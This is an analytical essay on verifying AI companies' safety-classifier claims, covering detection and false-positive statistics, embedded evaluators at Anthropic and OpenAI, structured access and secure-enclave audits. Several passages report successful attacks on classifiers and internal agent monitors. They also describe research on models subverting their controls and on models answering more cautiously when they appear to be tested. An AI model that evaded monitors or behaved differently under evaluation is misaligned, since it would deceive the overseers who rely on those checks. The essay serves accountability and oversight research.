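Software blogger paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that every successful break in Anthropic's own attack tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. In those cases the classifier fired, but the attacker still finished the task. Anthropic could fairly answer that a weaker model did the work, which is the purpose of a fallback, but a high detection rate doesn't guarantee that the whole system refuses to help.

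OpenAI's information sheet for its moderation model gives each category a single score that covers every possible threshold, so a reader can't get a detection rate from it. Google's model card for ShieldGemma, its open safety classifier, has a similar problem because it reports an "optimal" F1 score, which is the F1 at whichever threshold worked best on the test data.

### What Anthropic's percentages are percentages of

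Between June and September 2026, Anthropic published at least seven claims about how often its classifiers fire or how often they are right.

| Claim | Measured against | What kind of figure it is |
|---|---|---|
| More than 95% of Fable 5 sessions have no fallback | Sessions in "early data" | Trigger rate, reversed |
| The frontier-development safeguard affects about 0.03% | "Traffic", with no unit | Forecast of a trigger rate |
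| The cyber classifiers flagged 407 of 410 | Exploit-writing attempts | Detection rate |
| A new classifier blocks over 99% | Uses of one jailbreak technique | Detection rate |
| Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% | Earlier biology fallbacks | Change in a trigger rate |
| Cyber interventions fell by roughly 60% per session | Earlier interventions, for "some users" | Change in a trigger rate |
| Three classifiers have the lowest false-positive rates | Harmless items of an unstated kind | Ranking |

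The first claim appeared on launch day, so the "early data" must come from before the general release. Anthropic also worded it as safeguards triggering in less than 5% of sessions "on average". The share of requests this represents depends on session length. If 5% of sessions contain a flag and each request has the same independent chance of being flagged, that chance is 5% when sessions have one request, 0.26% when they have 20 and 0.05% when they have 100. Real flags cluster, since a biologist may trigger the classifier all day while an accountant never does. An average of 3%, for example, could mean that 3% of users can't use the model for their work at all.

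The 0.03% figure has the same weakness. Anthropic expected the affected traffic to come from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have affected at least 30% of their traffic. If they sent ten times the average, the share could have been as low as 3%. The forecast also applied to the invisible safeguard that Anthropic replaced within two days, and the company has said that a visible one can't be as narrowly targeted.

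The 99% figure is a detection rate for one technique. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that this technique had prompted American export controls on the models. Catching nearly every use of a known technique is a good result for a repair, but the figure doesn't estimate the detection rate for techniques that Anthropic hasn't seen.

Anthropic seems to have announced the same 85% reduction in interventions twice. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported at the September launch of Fable 5.1 that medical and biology questions would have 85% fewer interventions. Anthropic had given the same figure for its August update to Fable 5, and it writes that Fable 5.1 has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Readers who took the September figure as a second reduction would expect interventions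 to have fallen by almost 98% since June.

### The false-positive claim that decides who pays

The last claim in the table affects customers' bills. In its help article on model switching, Anthropic says it charges for requests that its biology, distillation and frontier-development classifiers block before any output. It chose these categories because they are "where our false positive rates are lowest as of September 2026". Refusals at the same stage in other categories are free.

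"Lowest" is only a ranking. The three rates could be 0.01% or 10%, provided that the others are higher.

The rates also depend on which harmless requests Anthropic counts. Suppose 1% of harmless requests concern biology, and the classifier blocks half of those and no other harmless requests. The false-positive rate is 0.5% across all harmless requests but 50% across harmless biology requests. A classifier for a rare subject can therefore have a very low overall rate while making the model useless to people who work on that subject.

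Anthropic's own definition of a false positive also varies. In its July post on cyber safeguards, Anthropic counts "genuinely benign prompts being blocked", including those it blocks deliberately as a safety margin. The September system card defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block", which would exclude the deliberate blocks. If a classifier blocks 200 of 1,000 harmless biology questions on purpose and another 10 by mistake, its false-positive rate is 21% by the July definition and about 1% by the September one. The help article gives neither definition.

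A customer who pays for a refusal needs to know what share of flagged requests are harmless. Even a precise false-positive rate doesn't measure that share, so it is the wrong number for deciding whom to charge. The share can be high even when the false-positive rate is tiny. In the example at the start, nearly three in four flagged requests were harmless. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens, so a blocked request of 100,000 tokens would cost 80 cents at the normal rate.

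Outsiders can sometimes get a firmer number from results that a company published for another purpose. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share the same weights, and Anthropic listed both in one benchmark table. Paddo reports that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and that Anthropic attributed the gap to the cyber safeguards in a footnote. The gap equals the share of tasks on which the safeguards intervened, multiplied by the average drop in score on those tasks. Since that drop can't exceed 100 points, the safeguards must have intervened on at least 5.1% of tasks, leaving aside random variation between runs. If paddo is right that the tasks involve no cyber work, these were all false positives.

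### Why a trigger rate can't reveal accuracy

Four of the seven claims are about trigger rates, which don't determine the detection rate. The two classifiers in this table each flag 1% of traffic but differ greatly in accuracy.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.1% | 1% |
| Detection rate | 95% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 0.906% | 0.505% |
| Trigger rate | 1% | 1% |
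| Harmful requests missed, per million requests | 50 | 5,000 |
| Share of flagged requests that are harmful | 9.5% | 50% |

Classifier B misses a hundred times as many harmful requests as classifier A, but it would look better to customers because it has fewer false alarms.

A company could remove this ambiguity by publishing two more numbers, neither of which would reveal anyone's words. The first is the share of flagged requests that are truly harmful, *p*, which the company can estimate by reviewing a random sample of what it has blocked. The second is the share of unflagged requests that are harmful, *m*, which takes a random sample of everything else. With *t* for the trigger rate, the detection rate *d* is then

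*d* = *pt* / (*pt* + *m*(1 − *t*)).

For classifier A, *pt* is 0.095% of traffic and the missed requests are another 0.005%, which gives 95%. For classifier B, both are 0.5%, which gives 50%.

The first sample takes little effort. With *p* and *t*, a reader can also closely estimate the false-positive rate, which is about (1 − *p*) × *t* when harmful requests are rare.

The second sample has to be large. Among 20,000 unflagged requests, a reviewer would expect to find about one harmful request with classifier A and about 101 with classifier B. Anthropic already has language models grade samples of traffic, so they could handle this volume, but their mistakes could distort the results. A grader that wrongly marked 0.5% of harmless requests as harmful would add about 100 false finds to each count, which would bring A's count up to B's true count. People would therefore have to check the 100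 or 200 requests that the grader marked as harmful. They would still miss any attack that both the classifier and the grader had missed.

### Surveys of what companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the third edition of a survey that scores AI developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of disclosure. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Part of the fall may come from changes to the survey, which added indicators on subjects such as monitoring and included several companies for the first time. The five companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, all scored in the middle.

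The index covers topics from training data to energy use, so a high score doesn't mean a company is open about its classifiers. It also awards points for disclosure, so a false statement can earn the same point as a true one.

In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the Norwegian research institute Simula compared the June card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It found that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because these depend on internal test software, proprietary methods, very large computing budgets or settings the public can't use. It found similar practices at OpenAI and Google, and credited Anthropic with disclosing more than either about how its models compare with competitors' and about test questions that had leaked into training data.

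Simula also criticises Anthropic for reporting declines in safety "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". This is only partly fair on self-harm. The safeguards paragraph in the card's executive summary opens by describing the new models as similar to earlier ones, but two sentences later it reports regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm.

### How much weight a card can bear

A system card is still the company's own report. The company picks the tests, writes the labelling rules, decides when to measure and can leave out results it doesn't like. In the June card, Anthropic reports that three of the 410 attempts escaped the classifiers, but readers can't tell how many other tests it ran and didn't publish.

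The best argument for cards is that they put claims on record that others can contradict. In the June card, Anthropic wrote that its frontier-development classifiers "should not impact the vast majority of AI development or research". Any group of AI researchers with ordinary accounts can test that by logging the refusals they get for a week. The hidden safeguard became public because the first version of the same card described it.

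A card isn't an entirely secure record, because the company that publishes it can change it. The original passage on that safeguard survives only because readers copied it. An auditor who relies on a card should save a dated copy.

A false statement in a card could embarrass Anthropic and also bring legal trouble, because the company publishes its cards alongside a compliance framework for California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice. That risk deters invented numbers much more than flattering ones. A regulator could prove that a reported 407 was really 307, but would find it much harder to disprove Anthropic's claim that breaking its cyber safeguards is "extremely difficult". Choosing a test set that gives flattering results doesn't require a false statement.

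A company's unfavorable results about its own models deserve more trust than its favorable ones, because it has little reason to invent them. In the September card, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 blocks more defensive coding than two of its other models. It also reports that the safeguards on one of those two, Claude Sonnet 5, do not catch all of the prohibited vulnerability finding in its test.

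Readers can also hold a company to a number more easily if the company has said beforehand what number would count as failure. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the card for the newest model, complains that Anthropic's biology results keep rising without reaching the next danger threshold, and asks what higher result would have crossed it. The same question applies to the classifiers. When the automated attacker completed 5% of its tasks on Fable 5, Anthropic judged that this didn't indicate a significant weakness, since some of the tasks were simple and could have legitimate uses. The judgement may be right, but the card names no failure rate that would have delayed the launch, so readers can't tell whether 10% would have led to a different decision.

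## What invited testers and embedded evaluators can establish

Outsiders whom a company lets in can check some of the claims in its system cards. Invited testers attack a model's safeguards for a limited time, before or after release, with more access than an ordinary customer has. Embedded evaluators work inside the company for weeks or months, using some of its internal systems and talking to its staff. Testers produce new evidence about a safeguard, while embedded evaluators can also examine the evidence the company already has.

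### What companies gave government testers

In September 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each described how two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, had tested their systems.

Anthropic let both bodies attack early versions of its classifiers before release. The testers could use models with the safeguards on or off, read internal documents about the safeguards' design and known weaknesses, consult detailed content rules, and see the classifiers' scores while testing. They found several ways past the early versions. Anthropic patched some of these individually, but said one discovery led it to restructure its safeguards.

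OpenAI gave the UK institute prototypes of its safeguards against biological misuse, models trained to help without refusing, internal policy guidance, and the written reasoning of its safety monitor. The institute sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

Each kind of access answers a question that an ordinary account can't.

| Access | What a tester can find out with it |
|---|---|
| The same model without its classifiers | Whether the classifier or the main model stopped a request |
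| Classifier scores | How close a missed request came to the threshold |
| Detailed content rules | Whether a decision is a mistake by the company's own standard |
| Safeguards that are not yet in use | Whether there is a weakness to fix before release |

Suppose a classifier acts on requests that score 0.5 or higher, and it misses two harmful requests, one scoring 0.49 and the other 0.02. A slightly lower threshold would catch the first, but catching the second would probably take new training data. In both cases, a customer would see only that the request was answered.

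A tester with the detailed content rules could also determine whether Anthropic's "bio" category is meant to catch dual-use research. The company's public pages are inconsistent on this point.

### When a search finds nothing

A single successful attack proves that a safeguard had a weakness on the day of the test, and the company can confirm it by repeating the attack. If testers find no weakness, that proves only that they did not find one with the time and access they had.

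Suppose skilled testers need an average of 500 hours to find a working attack on a classifier, and are equally likely to find one in any hour. A team that spends 200 hours has a 67% chance of finding nothing. It would need about 1,500 hours for a 95% chance of finding at least one attack. People who together spent 5,000 hours attacking the released product would find about ten on average.

Nobody knows in advance how long it takes on average to find a weakness, and the time depends on the testers' access. Testers who can see the classifier's scores and compare the protected model with an unprotected one should find weaknesses faster than ordinary attackers, so their failure is better evidence that the safeguard is strong. A report of a failed search therefore means little unless it states who searched, for how long, and with what access and tools.

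METR's summary of its pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the conditions of the work, so readers can see that the evaluation was mostly a review of Anthropic's evidence (METR, 2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, assessed the model's ability to do AI research, not its safeguards. It worked unpaid and had ten business days of access to the model, including its visible reasoning. It relied mainly on background information and material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests of its own. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

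Two other METR exercises came closer to testing a safety classifier. In the first, published in March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's own AI agents. In October, METR published a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out with an employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. These monitors look for misbehaviour by the companies' agents, not for harmful requests from users. Both exercises found weaknesses that METR called novel, which suggests that the companies' own testing had missed them.

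An evaluation can establish a weakness only for the period it covers. The OpenAI findings are outside evidence that the monitors could fail, but they describe the monitoring system as it was on and before 21 July. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The public therefore has only OpenAI's word that the monitors no longer fail in those ways.

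### Evaluators inside Anthropic

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, partly so that others could verify a slowdown in AI development. In mid-October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that the company had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR. By then Anthropic had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

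Anthropic gave the six-member team company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*.

Press reports gave different impressions of METR's freedom to publish. Boero (2026) wrote in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic would have no veto over the evaluators' conclusions. EconoTimes stressed that Anthropic could still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Both are compatible with the terms Amodei proposed in September, under which Anthropic could remove information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Evaluators could therefore publish a damaging conclusion but be unable to show the evidence for it.

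Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists testing model safeguards among Accenture's tasks, alongside attacking models and assessing their alignment. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. The Accenture arrangement is the Anthropic one most clearly relevant to classifiers, although Anthropic said in September that many details of embedded evaluation were still undecided. No standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

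### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised in September to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the organisations in its first phase. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems as the subjects. It also sets out protocols for matters such as conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

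The assessors' tasks are narrow. Six people from Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will spend four months at OpenAI. Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it will investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

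Transluce's assignment, to examine the quality of the company's tests, is a good model for auditing a classifier. Unlike a reader of a system card, an evaluator with the same kind of access to a classifier's test set could check whether the harmful examples are realistic, whether the harmless ones include difficult cases and whether any examples also appear in the training data.

Several AI safety researchers said the programme fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Even Apollo can speak freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else gets in touch, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx also objected that no assessor can read the company's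 internal Slack, where employees discuss their work.

Such messages could reveal why a team changed its classifier. A log might show that the team raised the threshold for one category in July, and the messages might show whether it did so because new tests had found too many false alarms or because a large customer had complained.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list and request official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, wrote that assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

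In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed OpenAI's choice of credible organisations for its voluntary programme, but agreed that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge.

Apollo negotiated what it calls "meta-transparency", the right to explain publicly the conditions under which it works. This makes the limits on its access easier to judge. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. If Apollo eventually reports that it found no subversion, readers will know that its limited access may be part of the reason.

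### What the public learned from METR's November report

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the fullest test so far of what the public can learn from such access. It concerned the speed of AI research at Anthropic, not safety classifiers, and most of the work took place before Anthropic announced employee-like access in October.

The assessment ran for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. The assessors held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They did not try Anthropic's unreleased models themselves, and Anthropic could decline individual requests.

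Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. METR could publish this conclusion freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Readers can examine one part of the case, METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The evidence that might have narrowed this range is harder to assess because the redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledged that this left the public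 relying on its judgement more than METR would have liked.

METR also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. With a table like this, readers can see that the published argument is incomplete, though they still can't check the missing evidence.

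The most useful finding for verifying company statements came from comparing the public and private versions of an Anthropic risk report. In the public version, published in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. METR could read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

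Anthropic's public wording was consistent with its central estimate, but it gave readers little idea of how close that estimate was to two. Outsiders could not have discovered this from the public version. An evaluator who saw the actual false-positive rates could likewise compare them with Anthropic's claim that three of its classifiers have its lowest rates.

METR also reviewed part of the August risk report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It could not have expressed both judgments if it had only been able to approve or reject the whole section.

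METR had planned to verify how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safe, but Anthropic dropped the check midway. METR had not yet reached any conclusion, so there is no sign that Anthropic was suppressing bad news. But a company that can drop checks could do so to hide bad results. Suppose an evaluator set out to measure detection rates for five classifiers, and the true rates were 99%, 98%, 97%, 95% and 60%. The average would be about 90%. If the company cancelled the fifth check, the average would rise to about 97%, and every published number would still be correct. Readers could spot the problem only if the evaluator had published the original plan or had the right to report the cancellation.

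### Who decides what to redact

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its responsible scaling policy, defended the redactions. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. His argument is stronger for a report on research speed than for most other reports, because if faster AI development is dangerous, publishing instructions for it would add to the danger METR was trying to measure.

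The redactions also protect Anthropic from its competitors, and outsiders can't tell which purpose a particular deletion served. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks a company that reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Both were commenting on Amodei's plan in September, before METR's report appeared.

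Chiodo's view seems too strong, given what METR could publish. METR contradicted the emphasis of a company's public statement, gave its own estimate and told readers where evidence was missing. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have preferred fewer redactions but considered them acceptable if the alternative was no report.

Six weeks before the report, Ajeya Cotra proposed a more demanding standard in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra works at METR but was giving her own views. She argued that outside scientists will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should be able to read the evidence and form their own view on difficult scientific questions instead of having to trust the evaluators' judgement. This would also let them judge the evaluators, since a company could otherwise choose friendly or incompetent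 ones without anybody noticing.

The published benchmark analysis does well by that standard, but the redacted evidence fails. Cotra accepts that perfect transparency is impossible, citing an earlier METR investigation in which the team described its methods but did not share its prompts or code.

### Money, jobs and access

Anthropic says independent evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of this requirement. It accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies provide access and free use of their models. In August 2026, METR reported around $71 million in commitments from the previous six months of fundraising.

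Through their partnership, Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Anthropic concedes that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so a damaging finding about a popular model could be awkward for that work.

An evaluator that takes no money from companies still depends on them for access. METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies supplied their most capable internal models and approved which non-public information METR could disclose. This dependence can matter even if no company makes a threat, because evaluators know that the companies decide whether to invite them back.

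Personal ties are another risk. During METR's work at Anthropic, one member of its team discussed a job with the company, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had that person's work reviewed by a colleague who didn't have the conflict. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods.

Chiodo worries that evaluators who have a desk in the office and go to staff drinks on Fridays may become friendly with employees and find it harder to criticise them. Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Yet Chiodo insists that auditors need access to people more than to documents, because a million documents can be as useless as none. Von Arx similarly favours interviewing staff because they can point out what an evaluator has missed. Rotating the evaluators and having a colleague outside the company review their conclusions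 would reduce the risk of capture without cutting them off from employees.

### What an embedded evaluator could do with a classifier

METR's list of its publications from 2023 to November 2026 includes reviews of risk reports, pre-release evaluations and attacks on internal monitors. None of the titles mentions the training or test data of a classifier that screens users' requests. But the access that companies now describe would be enough for a useful study.

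The evaluator could estimate the detection rate from random samples of flagged and unflagged requests, as a company could for its own reports. Suppose the classifier flags 0.1% of traffic, 60% of the flagged requests are harmful, and the evaluator finds three harmful requests in a sample of 20,000 unflagged ones. Caught harmful requests would then make up 0.06% of traffic and missed ones about 0.015%, so the classifier would catch about 80% of harmful requests.

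However, the second sample contained only three harmful requests, so chance in that sample alone means the detection rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 95%. With 30 harmful requests among 200,000 unflagged ones, the range would narrow to between 74% and 86%.

The evaluator should draw the samples directly from the company's logs. If the company supplies them, a reader has to trust that it left nothing out.

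New test requests sent from inside the company may produce misleading results. In August, Transluce reported that AI models behave differently depending on who appears to be asking. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but that models tended to answer more cautiously when the person appeared to work for an AI company. If the main model refuses more harmful requests when they look like tests, the whole system will seem safer than it is for the public, even if the classifier behaves the same way for everyone. Evaluators can avoid this problem by examining the classifier's decisions separately from the model's answers.

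Anthropic's stated reason for redacting METR's evidence would hardly apply to the results of such a study. A detection rate of 80% would not help a competitor train a better model. Security is a more plausible objection, since a low rate for one category could encourage attackers to concentrate on it. The company could fix the weakness first, then let the evaluator publish both the old rate and the new one. It would have better grounds for keeping the harmful examples and the exact threshold secret, but readers would then depend on the evaluator's labels. A second organisation could label a few hundred of the same requests, and publishing how often the two agreed would show how much the result depends on one evaluator's judgement.

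## Structured access and technical proofs

Few auditors will work inside an AI company as embedded evaluators. The rest have to work from outside, and researchers disagree about how much access they need.

### How much access an audit needs

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need to do more than send queries. A company that knows what an auditor will ask can adjust the answers without fixing the underlying flaw. An auditor with the model's weights can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and so search for failures much more efficiently than by guessing. This is harder with text than with images, but methods exist. Internal documents help the auditor decide what to test. For example, if they show that the annotators were an unrepresentative group, the auditor knows which biases to look for first.

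Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat black-box access as the minimum for any meaningful audit. They compare it with access to the training data, the training procedure and the model's design without its weights. The same data or procedure can produce many different models, as happened with the toxicity classifiers trained with different random seeds, so only the finished model gives conclusive evidence about its behaviour.

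According to Cen and Alur, queries expose no trade secrets, can test situations that haven't happened yet, and still work after a company redesigns its model. AI systems also suit this kind of audit because software, unlike a hiring committee, can answer thousands of questions. But a company that recognises an auditor's account can treat it differently, so Cen and Alur go too far when they write that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice.

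These positions are compatible. Cen and Alur accept that queries can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice. They differ from Casper and colleagues mainly because they think auditors often don't need access to the whole training process. For a safety classifier, whether auditors need that access depends on which of the six claims they want to check.

| Claim | What queries can show | What further access adds |
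|---|---|---|
| It covers the listed harms | Gaps in coverage | Labelling rules show whether the gaps are intentional |
| It catches most harmful items | The detection rate on items the auditor can safely write | Internal test results cover more dangerous items, and labelling rules show what counts as harmful |
| It blocks few harmless items | The false-positive rate on the auditor's items | Labelling rules separate mistakes from deliberate blocks |
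| Its errors fall evenly | Differences between groups and languages | Training data may show the cause |
| It withstands evasion | Individual attacks that work | Weights and scores help the auditor search, and internal test results show known weaknesses |
| It hasn't changed | Changes that affect the answers to repeated queries | Version records show every change |

Labelling rules matter for three of the six claims. Training data mainly help explain errors rather than measure them, although an auditor would also need the data to check whether the company had trained on its own test items. A company could therefore keep its most sensitive material private and still make most of these claims much easier to check.

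Even with more access, an audit needs a rule for who has to prove what. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test and compare its starting assumption to a legal presumption. Suppose a company says its classifier misses at most 2% of harmful items, and an auditor tests it on 500 such items. At the usual 5% significance level, the classifier fails only with 16 or more misses if the auditor has to disprove the claim, but passes only with four or fewer if the company has to prove it. A classifier with five to 15 misses would pass under the first rule and fail under the second, so a regulator should choose the rule before the test.

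### From controlled use to controlled research

Structured access began as an idea about releasing AI safely. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) proposed that developers keep their systems on their own servers and let people use them remotely, so that users can't modify them or reach their most dangerous capabilities. An ordinary Claude account provides this kind of access.

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) applied the idea to safety research. They reviewed published studies and interviewed researchers, and found that some projects had been dropped because researchers couldn't get access to suitable models. They proposed a research interface that would identify the exact model, show the probabilities behind its output, keep old versions available and let researchers train the model further. For someone testing a classifier,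 keeping old versions available would matter most, because a second team could then repeat the test on the same system.

A more recent proposal, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), explicitly covers safety classifiers. It defines three levels of access for outside evaluators.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the classifier | What the company tells them |
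|---|---|---|
| 1 | Switch it on and off | Which safeguards exist, and their known vulnerabilities |
| 2 | See its response to each request and answer | Thresholds, error rates and design |
| 3 | Test it separately from the main model | The safety datasets, including attack prompts |

A published taxonomy gives readers less than level 1 access. The government bodies that tested Anthropic's early classifiers had roughly level 2 access, because they could see scores and detailed content rules.

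Ordinary researchers have had much less access. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, reviewed the programmes of six developers with support from the Mozilla Foundation. Four of the six, including OpenAI and Anthropic, offered subsidised queries to researchers who applied, and decisions took about a month or longer. Researchers often couldn't study the filters and moderation systems around a model, and the developers shared nothing about how people used their products. Harrington and Vermeulen also warned that a company might put a slightly different model behind a research interface, and advised anyone checking the safety of a released product to test the public version.

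By 2026 some outsiders had much deeper access, but companies still largely decided who got it. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts for *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Google supported the project. They found no common framework for describing evaluators' access and no clear definition of the "sufficient" access that policies call for. RUSI's summary of a related event, *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, describes current approaches as fragmented and largely dependent on private companies.

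Casper and colleagues suggest secure rooms on the developer's premises for material that is too sensitive to send to outsiders. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities. Charnock and colleagues add precautions from other industries, such as escorts, accounts that expire automatically and logs of every file an auditor opens. An auditor in such a room could read a biology classifier's training examples without taking any away. But the public would see only the auditor's conclusions and would have to trust them.

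### A secret test of a secret classifier

Cryptography can replace some of that trust. Suppose an auditor has written 3,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless biology questions and wants to test a company's classifier. The auditor won't send the questions to the company, which could train on them, and the company won't hand over the classifier, because attackers could use a leaked copy to practise getting past it in private.

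Both can send their files to a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the machine's operator can't read it. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, and Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe ways to test language models like this. For a classifier, the test could work as follows:

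1. The company calculates a fingerprint of the classifier, including its weights and thresholds, and publishes it. The fingerprint (a cryptographic hash) is a short string that changes if any part of the classifier changes, but doesn't reveal what the classifier contains.
2. The auditor publishes a fingerprint of the questions and their labels, so neither side can swap its files later.
3. Both sides approve the program that will run the test. It may release only the number of errors in each category.
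4. The enclave starts, and its chip signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the software it is running. Both sides check that this is the program they approved.
5. Each side encrypts its files so that only this enclave can open them, then sends them in.
6. The enclave checks the files against the published fingerprints, puts every question through the classifier and compares the decisions with the labels.
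7. The enclave releases the error counts, with a signed statement that links them to both fingerprints, and shuts down.

If the classifier misses 24 harmful questions and flags 150 harmless ones, the public learns that its miss rate is 0.8% and its false-positive rate is 3%. This doesn't require showing the company any of the questions or giving the auditor access to the classifier.

The signed statement proves that this classifier made this number of errors on this test, provided that the enclave is secure. It doesn't prove that the labels are right or that the questions resemble what real users ask. A regulator could later demand the questions and use the fingerprint to confirm that they are the ones used in the test, but someone would still have to judge them.

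Error counts can leak secrets too. An auditor who could run the test on one question at a time would learn the classifier's decision on each question, and could use this to map its weaknesses. A dishonest company could submit a fake classifier that flags every question containing the word "anthrax", and the counts would reveal how many questions contain it. The two sides therefore need to limit the number of runs, and the auditor needs some assurance that the classifier is the real one.

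Some classifiers can't run alone in an enclave. The first stage of Anthropic's newer system reads the main model's internal activity, so an auditor could test it only by loading the main model as well. The largest models don't fit on one chip, and Trask and colleagues leave multi-machine enclaves to future work.

### Checking the classifier in production

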